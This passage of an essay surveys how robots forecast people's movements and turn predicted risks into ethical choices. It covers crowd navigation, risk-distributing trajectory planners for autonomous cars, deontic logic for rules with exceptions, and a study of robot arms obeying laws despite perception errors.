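DINO-WM, by Gaoyue Zhou and colleagues (2024), and Meta's V-JEPA 2 (2025) search through possible actions at run time. V-JEPA 2 learned from more than a million hours of internet video, and a version of it then learned the effects of actions from 62 hours of robot recordings. This version planned movements for real robot arms in laboratories that had supplied none of its training data. It took about 16 seconds to plan each action, compared with about 4 minutes for a model that generated video.

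The 16 seconds are more than ten times the 1.5 seconds available at the stairwell, and thousands of times longer than the Bayesian path forecasts take. Predicting where somebody will walk is a much narrower task than predicting what happens when an arm grips a cup, so the two forecasting times aren't directly comparable. But a designer who wants the broader forecast in an emergency would need a far faster model or would have to do most of the computation in advance.

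### Everywhere a person could be

While all these methods predict what is likely, reachability analysis computes every state that a person or robot could reach in a given time, within limits on how they can move. If the robot's path stays outside the person's set of reachable states, it can't hit them whatever they do, provided the limits are right.

If the only limit on a person's movement is a top speed of 2 metres per second, then after *t* seconds they could be anywhere within a circle of radius 2*t* metres, which has an area of π(2*t*)² square metres.

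| Time ahead | Radius | Area the person could reach |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 1 m | 3 m² |
| 1 s | 2 m | 13 m² |
| 2 s | 4 m | 50 m² |
| 3 s | 6 m | 113 m² |

Doubling the horizon quadruples the circle's area, and at 3 seconds the circle is larger than most rooms. Designers can shrink it by accounting for walls or by assuming limits on how quickly people change direction, but it still grows with the horizon, and each new limit is an assumption that could be wrong. A running child would already exceed the limit of 2 metres per second.

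The guarantee is most useful over short times. A robot that can stop within half a second can check that nobody could reach its stopping path, and repeat the check as it moves. The method is much less useful for deciding whom to help. Everybody within 6 metres of the stairwell could reach it in 3 seconds, including people who are walking away, and a robot that assumed they would all fall would try to rescue every one of them.

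### When people react to the robot

The robot's best action depends on where people will go, but people also change course in response to the robot. If the robot forecasts their paths first and then plans its own around them, it leaves out its effect on where they go.

*Experiments in Artificial Culture* (Winfield and Blackmore, 2021) describes two e-puck robots approaching each other head on, each using a consequence engine to simulate the other. In four runs out of five, one robot turned first and they passed without difficulty. In the fifth, both turned into each other's way at the same moment and shuffled about before getting past, as people sometimes do on a pavement. Neither robot's simulation could guarantee that the other would not change its plan at the same time.

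When a robot's surroundings become complex enough, as they may in a crowd, its planner classifies every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes unnecessary evasive movements. Trautman and Krause (2010) call this the freezing robot problem in *Unfreezing the Robot*.

If a robot allows for everywhere that each person in a dense crowd might go, the combined areas soon block every path. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) calls this an uncertainty explosion and considers it one of the reasons robots get stuck. Trautman and Krause argue that uncertainty has little to do with the problem. Even if the robot knew exactly where each person was going to walk, there might be no gap wide enough for it. People get through because others move over a little, and a forecast that leaves this out won't include the gap that opens when they do.

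Their remedy is to predict everyone's path jointly, including the robot's. The model starts with separate probabilities for each path, and then multiplies the probability of each combination by a factor for every pair and every moment:

factor = 1 − α*e*^(−*d*/(2*h*²))

Here *d* is the distance between the pair, *h* sets the safety margin and α, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the model penalises closeness. With α = 0.9 and *h* = 0.5, for example, the factor is about 0.40 at 20 centimetres and 0.98 at 2 metres. This makes near-collisions between people and the robot improbable, so futures in which everyone gives way a little become more probable. The robot finds the most probable combination and follows its own part of it.

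In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested this in a university cafeteria at lunchtime. The robot had to cross 6 metres of floor among diners who had been given no instructions. A run counted as unsafe if the robot came within a metre of someone, neither was making progress towards avoiding the other, and the operator had to stop the robot.

| How the robot predicted people | Unsafe runs | All runs | Share unsafe |
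|---|---|---|---|
| Separately | 80 | 126 | 63% |
| Jointly, with one destination each | 25 | 89 | 28% |
| Jointly, with several possible destinations each | 21 | 108 | 19% |

This is good evidence that joint prediction helps, though the measure partly depended on the operator's judgement. The researchers acknowledge that the operator, who walked within a few metres of the robot, probably also influenced the crowd. None of the planners worked reliably above 0.8 people per square metre, when the diners stood almost shoulder to shoulder.

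The team also tested a planner that could only drive straight ahead and looked half a second into the future, the time the robot needed to stop. It was never unsafe, but when it started in a crowd of more than 0.55 people per square metre, it crept along or stopped until the crowd thinned. If we counted only the harm the robot causes, this would be the best of the autonomous planners, but it would be of little use at the stairwell.

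A later experiment seems to suggest the opposite. In *From Crowd Motion Prediction to Robot Navigation in Crowds*, Poddar, Mavrogiannis and Srinivasa (2023) tested Social GAN, a network that predicts the motion of people and robot jointly, on a robot that balances on a ball. The robot chose among ten directions, ten times a second. With three people walking normally, the network's error in predicting final positions was 0.39 metres when it drew 20 samples, against 0.64 metres for a prediction that assumed constant velocity. Yet the robot was no safer or faster with Social GAN than with the constant-velocity prediction.

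The most likely reason is that there was more room. Three people in 16 square metres is a density of about 0.19 people per square metre, while in the cafeteria separate prediction failed more than half the time at densities of about 0.3 and above. The controller also looked only 1 second ahead, and assuming constant velocity works best over such short times. Better forecasts may matter little when the robot can go round people, but much more when it needs them to make way.

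People can make way for a robot only if they notice it and are able to move. The original cafeteria robot was nearly invisible to diners in a crowd, so the researchers gave it a bulkier body, a tablet for a face and a sun hat. A planner that relies on everybody stepping aside could also be dangerous for somebody with a walking frame. *Frozone* (Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues, 2020) relies less on cooperation. The robot predicts where it might freeze or get in people's way and steers around that area, and they report over 80% less freezing in difficult scenarios. This approach suits a delivery robot better than one that has to reach somebody in the middle of the crowd.

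### What a forecast of movement leaves out

Most of these methods predict where people and things will be and whether they will touch. An ethical evaluation also depends on how those outcomes would affect the people concerned. A collision at walking pace may only annoy a healthy adult but break an 85-year-old's hip, even if the positions and speeds are identical. To predict injuries, the robot needs a further model that accounts for the person's age, which part of the body it would hit, and whether they are likely to fall. The e-puck's engine did not predict injuries, because its designers had decided in advance that every slow collision scores 4.

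Distress is harder to predict because a robot can cause it without touching anyone. Roboticists often use distance from people as a proxy for it. For example, the controller that Poddar and colleagues used penalises entering people's personal space and making moves that might surprise them. This probably captures some of the discomfort a robot causes, but not the fear of somebody with dementia who doesn't understand why a machine is following them, even if it stays outside their personal space.

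Movements alone don't show whether a person has consented. A robot that blocks a doorway may be stopping a confused resident from walking into traffic or detaining somebody who has a right to leave, and its movements can look exactly the same in both cases. To tell the cases apart, the robot needs to know what the person wants, understands and has agreed to. A faster simulator wouldn't supply this information, a point Dennis and Fisher made about free will and privacy.

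A world model might capture some of these things, since a compressed image can include a facial expression. But training rewards it for predicting the next state, not for recording whether somebody is frightened. Even if the model encodes that information, designers would have to train a separate component to extract it, using examples that people had labelled.

Trust also changes over a much longer period than any of these forecasts cover. If a robot wrongly blocks a resident's way three times in a week, she may ignore it the fourth time, when the danger is real. Each of the three forecasts could have been accurate about the next ten seconds and still have left out her loss of trust.

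## How predicted outcomes are turned into an ethical choice

If its forecasts are good enough to use, the robot has an estimate, for each action it could take, of how likely each person nearby is to get hurt and how badly. It still has to use these estimates to choose one action. There are several reasonable ways to do this, and they can lead to different choices from the same forecasts.

### Five rules for comparing risks

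Most of the rules start from risk, which is probability multiplied by severity. If action *a* would injure person *i* with probability *pᵢ*(*a*), and the injury would have severity *hᵢ*(*a*), that person's risk is

*Rᵢ*(*a*) = *pᵢ*(*a*) × *hᵢ*(*a*)

The robot can then compare its actions in at least five ways:

- Least expected harm: choose the action with the smallest sum of risks, Σ *Rᵢ*(*a*).
- Least harm to the worst-off person: choose the action with the smallest individual maximum, max *Rᵢ*(*a*).
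- Most equal distribution: choose the action with the smallest total difference, Σ |*Rᵢ*(*a*) − *Rⱼ*(*a*)|, over all pairs of people.
- Strict priority: put several criteria in order, and use each one only to break ties on those before it.
- Hard constraint, then optimisation: exclude every action that puts anybody's risk above a cap, and choose the smallest sum among the rest.

For example, a robot might have three possible actions and two people, A and B, in its way. Any injury would be equally severe, so only the probabilities of injury differ.

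| Action | Risk to A | Risk to B | Sum | Largest risk | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.05 |

Action 2 has the lowest total risk, but B bears all of it. Action 1 has the lowest maximum risk to any one person and the most equal split. A cap of 0.12 per person rules out action 2, and action 3 has a lower total risk than action 1. Under strict priority, a robot that must protect A first picks action 2, while one that must protect B first picks action 1.

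The forecasts are the same under every rule, so improving the simulator wouldn't determine which action is right. Each rule also has a known weakness. Under equality alone, an action that gives both people a risk of 0.50 would rate as highly as action 1. Under strict priority, such as the e-puck's rule of putting the human before the robot, a tiny gain on one criterion outweighs any loss on the next. With a cap, the choice depends heavily on where the designers set it. A cap of 0.10 allows only action 1, while a cap of 0.16 also allows action 2, which is then chosen. If the cap is below 0.10, no action passes, and the robot needs some other way to choose.

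### A car that distributes risk

The fullest implementation of these rules is for cars. In *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2023), Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp combine five principles: low total risk, equal risk, protection of the worst-off, responsibility and a cap on acceptable risk. They worry that buyers want cars that protect the people inside, which gives manufacturers a reason to shift risk onto everybody else. For example, a car driving between a truck and a cyclist can shift risk onto the cyclist by keeping a little closer to them.

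Their planner repeats four steps:

1. It generates many possible trajectories and estimates every road user's risk on each of them.
2. It sorts the trajectories into four levels: physically impossible, leading to a collision, above the risk cap, and valid.
3. It calculates a cost for each trajectory in the best level that contains any.
4. It picks the cheapest one, which the car follows until the next time step.

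This ordering lets the planner choose an action even when none meets the cap. If no action is valid, the planner moves down a level and compares actions by risk alone. Otherwise, it also penalizes discomfort and slow progress.

To estimate severity, the planner calculates how abruptly a collision would change each party's speed. For party A, hit by party B at an angle α, with masses *m* and speeds *v*, the change is

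Δ*v* = *m*(B) / (*m*(A) + *m*(B)) × √(*v*(A)² + *v*(B)² − 2*v*(A)*v*(B) cos α)

For example, if a 1,500-kilogram car travelling at 10 metres per second hits a stationary 75-kilogram pedestrian, the pedestrian's speed changes by about 9.5 metres per second and the car's by 0.5. A curve fitted to American crash records converts the change in speed into a probability of serious injury, *H*. There are separate curves for people in vehicles and for unprotected people such as cyclists. A road user's risk on a trajectory is the highest value of collision probability times *H* at any moment.

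Geisslinger and colleagues then combine the risks in one formula:

*J*(risk) = *w*(B)*J*(B) + *w*(E)*J*(E) + *w*(M)*J*(M) − *w*(B)*J*(R)

*J*(B) is the average risk of all road users, and *J*(E) is the average difference in risk between pairs of them. *J*(M) is the greatest harm anybody could suffer, however unlikely, raised to a power of at least 1. Each weight *w* sets how much its term matters.

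*J*(R) reduces the weight the planner gives to risks faced by people who are responsible for the danger, for instance because they broke a traffic rule. It multiplies each person's risk by their share of responsibility, which is always below 1, and adds up the results. It is partly meant to discourage pedestrians from stepping out on purpose because they know the car will stop. Geisslinger and colleagues admit that a planner can't easily distinguish a careless pedestrian from one who is running for their life.

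They use the weight *w*(B) twice so that the car never tries to increase a responsible person's risk, but the formulas as printed don't guarantee this, because *J*(B) divides the risks by the number of road users and *J*(R) does not. With ten road users, a pedestrian who is 20% responsible adds a tenth of their risk to the cost through *J*(B) and subtracts a fifth of it through *J*(R). Considering only these two terms, endangering that pedestrian lowers a trajectory's cost. Dividing both terms by the same number would fix this.

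### Who bore the harm in simulation

The researchers ran the ethical planner, with equal ethical weights and no responsibility term, through 2,000 scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection of recorded and hand-made traffic situations. They compared it with a selfish planner, which minimised only the car's own risk, and a standard planner, which ignored risk. Among the 100 highest risks that each planner produced, those to pedestrians and cyclists were clearly lower with the ethical planner than with the selfish one, while the car's own risks were similar. Simulated crashes caused about the same harm to road users outside the car under the ethical and selfish planners, which the researchers attributed partly to the small number of crashes.

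Geisslinger (2024), in *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, took the weights from an online survey instead. He calculated average weights of 53.5% for total risk, 34.7% for the worst-off and 11.7% for equality from 247 people's answers to nine questions. He then reran the 2,000 scenarios with these weights and with each principle alone. The table shows the total severity of all injuries. Its column for other road users comes from subtracting the vulnerable group's figure from his figure for everyone outside the car.

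| Planner | The car itself | Vulnerable road users | Other road users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total risk only | 9.32 | 1.58 | 4.00 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 0.89 | 4.61 | 20.24 |
| Worst-off only | 16.26 | 5.10 | 6.55 | 27.91 |
| Survey weights | 9.48 | 1.50 | 4.23 | 15.21 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 3.41 | 3.16 | 15.54 |
| Standard | 12.30 | 7.75 | 8.63 | 28.68 |

Considering risk at all brought the biggest improvement, since even the selfish planner cut total harm by nearly half. Switching from the selfish planner to the survey weights barely changed the total but cut harm to vulnerable road users by 56%. Geisslinger describes this as a shift of harm from vulnerable people to the car. By subtraction, though, harm to the car rose by only 0.51, while harm to other road users rose by 1.07. Most of the shifted harm therefore fell on people who, like the vulnerable road users, had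 not chosen to ride in the car.

I wouldn't read much into the exact figures. One person's harm can't exceed 1, so the reduction of 1.91 for vulnerable road users could come from as few as two serious injuries in 2,000 scenarios. Many of the scenarios are also deliberately difficult. The other vehicles never react, so one may slowly drive into the back of a car when a real driver would have braked.

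The principle of protecting the worst-off did badly for the people it seems designed to protect, probably because *J*(M) includes the severity of a collision but not its probability. A likely collision at low speed may therefore score better than a very unlikely one at high speed. The principle couldn't separate the actions in the three-action example, because the worst possible injury is the same in every row. The worst-off rule in that example is a different principle, which compares risks.

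Capping risk reduced harm more than the choice between selfish and ethical weights did. With a maximum risk of 0.00001, total harm under the survey weights fell from 15.21 to 12.00. But in the standard planner, average risk rose by about a fifth when Geisslinger tightened the cap from 0.0001 to 0.000001, probably because so few trajectories could meet it.

A cap also needs a long enough forecast. In one test, a strict cap kept the car behind a slow scooter instead of letting it overtake into oncoming traffic. This worked when the planner predicted 2 seconds ahead. In further tests with only 1 second, it could not properly assess the danger of overtaking and could enter situations whose risks it had not foreseen.

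The 2022 paper gives no computing time. In Cosmos' *Who should the autonomous vehicle kill*, Geisslinger puts it at a fraction of a second for thousands of possible behaviours. That is encouraging, but it is not a measurement on a car's own computer. The team's university, the Technical University of Munich (TUM, 2023), reported that the team had validated the software only in simulation and planned to test it on the road with a research vehicle called EDGAR.

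### Whose view of the risk?

In *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*, Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) objected that the planner takes some ethical principles out of context and that its principles can directly oppose each other in certain scenarios. The principles also conflict in the three-action example. This counts against any claim that the formula reconciles them, but it is a weaker objection to using a formula, because weights are needed when principles conflict.

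Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, found a different gap. The planner estimates everyone's risk from what the car knows, while other people know different things. A car that overtakes through somebody's blind spot and then cuts in may have calculated that the move is safe, but the other driver has had no chance to see it coming. Their planner therefore makes two estimates for each encounter: the risk to the car given its uncertainty about the other road user, and the risk to the other road user given their uncertainty about the car. The collective cost is the average of the two:

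*J*(collective) = (*J*(egoistic) + *J*(altruistic)) / 2

In tests on 683 CommonRoad scenarios, the collective planner raised the car's risk by 7.5% to 8.7% and lowered the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3%, compared with an egoistic planner that considered only the car's perspective. At a junction, for example, the collective planner waited for a vehicle to pass, while the egoistic planner turned in front of it. A purely altruistic planner did worse than either, because it put the car at much greater risk without consistently lowering other people's risk much below the level the collective planner achieved.

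These percentages measure predicted risk, which the planner was designed to minimise, and do not show how many crashes it would prevent. Tolksdorf and colleagues also set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand to low, moderate or high, because models of how other people see an automated car are still at an early stage. A car on the road would also have to estimate that uncertainty.

*Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) gives some independent support for considering risk explicitly. It presents *EthicAR*, a planner that learns by trial and error and has an ethical and a selfish mode. The developers counted moments when a collision was close and the risk to others was high. The ethical mode had only three, and the selfish mode also had markedly fewer than a standard planner.

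### Choosing only among permitted plans

In a weighted sum, a large enough gain in speed can outweigh a small increase in somebody's risk. Designers who find this unacceptable can separate the ethical principle from the task objective. *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making* (Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein, 2021) describes a robot that does its task as well as it can using only the policies that an ethical principle permits.

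The method builds on the Markov decision process, the standard model of decisions made in sequence, which the survey *Fairness and Sequential Decision Making* (2023) also takes as its starting point. The model lists the states the robot can be in, the actions it can take, the probability that each action leads to each next state, and a reward for progress on the task. If *V*(π) is the expected reward of a policy π, which covers every state, and the principle ρ gives 1 to a permitted policy and 0 to a forbidden one, the robot looks for

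the π with the highest *V*(π) such that ρ(π) = 1

The principle might forbid certain states outright, limit how far the robot may neglect its duties, or allow only what a moral exemplar has done in similar situations. These forms correspond roughly to strict prohibitions, weighable duties and virtue ethics. Because ρ applies to the whole policy, it can exclude a harmless first step that leaves the robot with only harmful options. The e-puck's engine could not do this. Planners can also solve such a model in advance, so that the robot only has to look up its next action, provided the model includes the robot's current situation. However, checking whole plans is much harder than checking single actions.

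Svegliato and colleagues define the "price of morality" as the value of the best policy overall minus the value of the best permitted one. If a delivery robot takes 40 seconds to go through a ward and 55 to go round it, the price of morality for a rule against entering the ward at night is 15 seconds per delivery. Tightening a principle can never reduce this difference, because it leaves fewer policies to choose from. If the principle rules out every policy, the robot's optimisation problem has no solution.

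Other driving planners show how this loss of performance can vary. *Online Risk-Bounded Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles in Dynamic Environments* (2019) describes a car that turns left across traffic under a fixed limit on risk. With a small limit, the car avoided collisions but needed more time, because the planner waited until it was certain enough. With a large limit, the car completed fewer turns successfully. Tolksdorf and colleagues found a much smaller loss at T-junctions, where the collective planner covered 0.6% to 1.2% less distance than the egoistic one, although the altruistic planner covered up to 11% less. Neither study uses the method of Svegliato and colleagues, so these results only suggest how much performance that method might lose.

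### Rules with exceptions

Risk scores suit injuries better than promises, consent or privacy, which people usually express as rules, most of them with exceptions. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (Nallur, 2020) surveys programs that check a robot's actions against rules, and reports that an early one written in formal logic had trouble with even simple contradictions. In classical logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so a robot required both to block a path and to leave it clear could derive that any action is permitted.

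Defeasible deontic logic is designed to avoid this. Deontic logic deals with what somebody must or may do. O(*x*) means that *x* is obligatory, O(not *x*) that it is forbidden, and P(*x*) that it is permitted. "Defeasible" means that a rule's conclusion holds only until a stronger rule defeats it. A robot in a care home might have these rules, for example:

1. Normally, O(leave residents' paths clear).
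2. If a resident is heading for the stairwell, O(block the path).
3. If that resident can manage the stairs and wants to use them, P(leave the path clear).

Rule 3 is stronger than rule 2, and rule 2 is stronger than rule 1. When a resident walks to lunch, only rule 1 applies. If she turns towards the stairwell, rule 2 defeats it and the robot has to block her way. If the robot then learns that she climbs the stairs every day and wants to do so now, rule 3 defeats rule 2, so the robot no longer has to block her and rule 1 applies again. This works without deleting a rule or listing every combination of circumstances in advance.

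The logic can also represent duties that arise after a violation, which philosophers call contrary-to-duty obligations. The robot must not bump into anyone, but if it does, it must stop and call a carer. Some versions write this as a chain:

O(do not bump) ⊗ O(stop and call a carer)

The symbol ⊗ means that the second duty takes effect if the robot breaks the first. The order matters because, if the robot treated the two duties as equal alternatives, bumping into people and then calling a carer would be as acceptable as avoiding them. Under ⊗, calling a carer repairs some of the damage, but the bump is still a violation. This suits a robot that has missed its deadline, because it can no longer fulfil its duty to prevent the fall and its duty to get help has just begun.

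*Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025) presents a learning agent built on a related logic by the philosopher John Horty. In a simulated world, the agent has to deliver a package across a narrow bridge. If somebody is on the bridge, it has a reason not to push them off, and if somebody is in the water, it has a reason to rescue them. When it can't do both, it follows the rule with the higher priority.

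The agent learns these rules from corrections. If it passes a drowning person, a "moral judge" (here, a program standing in for a group of people) signals that it had a reason to help. The agent then adds a rule that applies whenever someone is in the water. It uses a filter to block moves that would push someone off the bridge, and a neural network to learn how to carry out a rescue.

Reasons like these are easier to explain to a bystander than a weighted sum, but Dargasz acknowledges that such reasons neglect consequences and their probabilities. The duty to rescue is the same whether an attempt is almost certain to work or almost certain to fail. Rule 2 in the care home has the same difficulty, since the robot can only estimate the probability that a resident is "heading for the stairwell". Somebody has to decide how high that estimate must be before the rule applies, so the logic again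 depends on a number.

### Do the numbers hide the value choices?

A common objection is that formulas make moral decisions look like technical ones. A weight of 0.12 for equality, for example, determines how much extra danger one person may face for the benefit of the rest. The philosophers Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair argue, in a book reviewed by Hölzer (2025) in *Enter Technico*, that the public must decide whom self-driving cars save, whether it wants to or not. If a company sets such weights in a parameter file that the public doesn't see, it makes that decision on the public's behalf.

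The objection is right about some of the numbers in the Munich planner. Geisslinger and colleagues say they do not want to judge whether death is worse than a lifelong disabling injury. But their severity scale is the probability of a serious injury *or worse*, so a collision that is certain to break somebody's leg badly and one that is certain to kill them both score close to 1. Treating the two as almost equally severe is itself an ethical judgement. The researchers also leave out age, in line with ethics committees that reject discrimination by personal characteristics, but this makes the planner underestimate the harm of hitting a frail person.

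Because *J*(B) is an average over road users, a pedestrian's risk counts for a tenth as much in that term with 20 people in view as with two, while the penalty for driving slowly stays the same. A crowd of safe bystanders could therefore lead the planner to accept slightly more risk to one person to save time, at least until that risk reaches the cap.

The reply to the objection is that anyone can find these choices, because the team wrote them down and released the code. Nobody can see how a human driver weighs a cyclist's safety against being late, and a neural network trained on human driving would copy that weighting without making it explicit. Because the formulas are published, Kirchmair and Paulo can dispute the principles, and Tolksdorf and colleagues can dispute the perspective. I think this reply succeeds against anyone who would rather leave the numbers out, since a robot that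 chooses between risks to two people gives those risks relative weights whether or not its designers wrote them down.

It is weaker as a defence of any particular set of numbers, because publishing a formula doesn't show people what it will do. Few readers would guess from *J*(M) that protecting the worst-off would do more than three times as much harm to vulnerable road users as minimising total risk. The results for each group show more than the weights do, so designers should publish both. Nallur points out that a small change in the NAO robot's code, even a typo, could reverse its priorities.

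The survey doesn't settle the matter either. About 80% of its participants were men, most were German, and people aged 20 to 30 were the largest group. Their answers also varied widely, so the average weights may describe almost none of them. But the three principles fit most people's answers. For 80.6% of participants, some set of weights was consistent with all nine choices, compared with about 7% for random answers.

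### When nobody is sure which principle is right

Designers have to decide how a robot will act even when they can't agree on an ethical principle. Nallur found no consensus on which ethical theory suits a given domain. The simplest response is to use the principle that seems most likely to be right and ignore the others, but then a principle judged 40% likely to be right has no influence if another is judged more likely.

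Another option is to weight each principle by how confident the designers are in it. Suppose they are 60% confident that the sum of risks is what matters and 40% confident that the largest individual risk is. In the three-action example, the scores are

- action 1: 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.160
- action 2: 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.16 = 0.160
- action 3: 0.6 × 0.17 + 0.4 × 0.11 = 0.146

Action 3 wins and seems a sensible compromise, although neither principle ranks it first. This result assumes that a point on one scale matters as much as a point on the other. If the designers gave largest risk ten times the weight, action 1 would win. The weighting doesn't follow from the principles, and some principles, such as an absolute prohibition, may not have a scale at all.

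Other methods avoid converting everything into one number. HERA, a system Nallur describes, expresses several ethical principles as logical formulas and checks an action against each of them, using a model of causes and effects that people must build beforehand. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) addresses cases where a plan's outcomes are uncertain and moral theories disagree about the plan. It draws on the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's idea of hypothetical retrospection, in which the decision-maker imagines looking back from each possible outcome and chooses the action that would be easiest to defend, given what was known at the time.

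A robot with little time can still check whether the disagreement between ethical rules affects its choice. Once it has run its rollouts, scoring them under three rules instead of one adds little computation. If all three rules pick the same action, the robot can take it without anyone having settled which rule is right. Geisslinger found that the differences between his planners were hardly noticeable in most individual scenarios, but in some, the trajectories that two principles preferred were more than 10 metres apart after 2 seconds. The robot can't simply average the two trajectories, because if one passes a pedestrian on the left and the other on the right, the path halfway between them leads into the pedestrian.

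## How forecast errors become wrong verdicts

A robot can apply the right rule and still reach the wrong verdict if its forecast is wrong. The proofs about the e-puck's engine did not rule this out, because they held whether or not the simulator's predictions were correct. *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) measured how often forecast errors lead to wrong verdicts when a simulated robot arm has to obey a dozen laws.

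### A robot arm with laws to obey

The arm pushes a 9-centimetre cube across a grid of nine cells, each 13.3 centimetres wide. The cube always starts in an outer cell and has to reach the opposite one, so the straight route crosses the centre cell, which the law forbids. When a coloured sign turns yellow, the arm must first take the cube to one of two checkpoint cells. If the cube has not been in the centre, its arrival turns the sign green and makes the centre legal. If it has been in the centre, the sign turns red and the arm must stop.

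The robot chooses each push as follows:

1. A planner proposes many pushes and combines them into plans of up to three pushes.
2. A learned world model, DINO-WM, predicts the state after each push as a list of numbers.
3. Probes, which are components trained to extract particular facts from those numbers, read off the cube's position and the sign's colour.
4. A program uses defeasible deontic logic to work out from these facts what the law forbids, requires or permits.
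5. The arm carries out the first push of the chosen plan, and the process starts again.

The researchers compared four agents, which differ in how they use the law or in what they know:

- The realistic agent ignores the law and picks the plan that brings the cube closest to its goal.
- The social agent removes every push that it predicts will be illegal.
- The deviant agent removes nothing, but counts each predicted violation as a loss of 6.7 centimetres of progress.
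- The oracle obeys the law as the social agent does, but gets its facts from the simulator itself, so its perception is perfect.

Each agent attempted eight tasks in 50 variations, which makes 400 runs. A run counted as law-abiding only if no part of the cube entered an illegal cell.

The social agent obeyed the law in 64.7% of its runs, 5.9 times as often as the realistic agent. The social agent reached the goal in only 66.2% of its runs, because a violation turned the sign red and froze the arm. The deviant agent reached the goal in 95.8% of its runs, but obeyed the rule about the centre cell in fewer than half of them.

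The social agent also responded to changes in the law rather than simply learning to avoid the centre. It moved the cube there in 7.4% of the decisions where it could have done so illegally, and in 53.5% once the sign was green.

With perfect perception, the oracle obeyed in 93% of runs. Waldner and colleagues attribute the difference of 28.3 percentage points to errors in perception and prediction rather than to the legal reasoning.

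### An average error of three centimetres

The predicted position of the cube after a push was off by 3.1 centimetres on average, less than a quarter of a cell. A cube in the middle of a cell has only (13.3 − 9) ÷ 2 = 2.15 centimetres to spare on each side, so an average error in the wrong direction is enough to put part of it over the line. One prediction in ten was off by at least 6.7 centimetres, and one in a hundred by at least 19, which is more than a whole cell.

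Waldner and colleagues call this problem the grounding isomorphism gap. In research on law and computing, isomorphism means that the encoded rules match the legal text. The facts a robot reasons from must also match the world, and here they often didn't.

The errors also made the robot repair violations that had not happened. If the cube is in the centre illegally, one law obliges the arm to move it to the nearest legal cell. This is a contrary-to-duty obligation, like the duty to call a carer after bumping into somebody. The social agent came under this obligation 129 times, but in 68 of those cases the cube was not in the centre. The arm then changed its goal unnecessarily, which the compliance figures do not reflect.

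The repair duty is still worth having. During each run of a second experiment, the researchers added a law that required the cube to be returned to its starting cell and cancelled any permission for it to be in the centre. When the law was added, the cube was in the centre in 152 of the 400 runs, with permission in 112 of them. In 114 of those 152 runs, the arm had moved the cube out of the centre by the next step.

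The researchers could count the false repairs because the system logs every rule that applies and the facts behind it, and the simulator provides the cube's actual position. An investigator with a real robot's log would need an independent record of what happened, such as a motion-capture recording, to tell which logged facts were false.

### One rule with several meanings

The rule "Stay out of the centre cell" leaves engineers to decide what must stay out and when. It could apply to the cube's midpoint or to the whole cube. It could apply only where the cube comes to rest between pushes, or all along its path. Waldner and colleagues scored the same runs under all four readings.

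| What must stay out of the centre | Realistic agent | Social agent | Deviant agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint, at rest | 35.2% | 97.8% | 68.0% |
| Midpoint, whole path | 13.8% | 94.8% | 55.7% |
| Whole cube, at rest | 13.0% | 83.3% | 49.7% |
| Whole cube, whole path | 11.3% | 65.5% | 44.8% |

The social agent's compliance ranges from 65.5% to 97.8% across four readings of the rule, although the arm's behavior did not change. All four readings are faithful to the rule. The researchers call this the ontological isomorphism gap, meaning that one legal conclusion can become several different limits on movement. Similarly, if a rule says a robot must not enter a resident's bedroom, somebody has to decide whether reaching an arm through the doorway counts as entering.

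The last two rows also show that in 17.8% (83.3% − 65.5%) of the social agent's runs, the cube entered the centre only while moving between two resting positions. These are just over half of the runs that broke the strictest reading. The planner uses only the resting positions, so it may also need to forecast the path between them to prevent such violations.

The researchers rescored old runs, so the table doesn't show what would happen if the planner enforced a different reading. With a looser reading, the arm might well pass closer to the centre.

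### Where the time went

A legal verdict took 16.6 milliseconds on average, while the planner spent 12.5 seconds, about 750 times as long, on each push that the arm carried out. Even an instant verdict would therefore have saved almost no time. In the 1.5 seconds available at the stairwell, the legal program could deliver about 90 verdicts, but the planner couldn't finish choosing one push. Cognizant AI Lab's *Can We Build the Law Into How Robots Act?* (2026), a summary from the laboratory where most of the team work, also concludes that the legal judgement was not the main bottleneck. Faster forecasting and plan search would speed up a robot of this kind more than faster legal verdicts would.

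Ethical reasoning may not always be this fast. This robot had twelve short rules, one cube that could not rotate, and probes for only two kinds of fact. To reason about consent, promises and the conflicting interests of several people, it would need more rules and many more facts, and the experiment didn't test how the reasoning time would grow. Some of those facts would also be much harder to check than the position of a cube.

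### Leaving a margin for error

The simplest remedy is a safety margin. Waldner and colleagues made the social agent treat the cube as extending 4 centimetres further than it does. Compliance rose from 64.7% to 88.7%, which closed most of the gap with the oracle, and the arm also reached its goal more often.

The margin could not have been much wider. A cube in the middle cell of one side can be at most 13.3 − 9 = 4.3 centimetres from the centre before it sticks out over the edge of the grid, but a margin that covered 90% of the errors, whatever their direction, would have to be 6.7 centimetres. The researchers leave the choice of the best margin to future work and point out that no such margin can deal with errors larger than a cell.

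A margin also changes which mistakes a robot makes. At the stairwell, a robot that treats the opening as a metre wider than it is will miss fewer falls, but it will block more people who were going to walk past safely. Whether the margin is justified depends on how bad a needless obstruction is compared with a fall.

### Margins with a stated coverage rate

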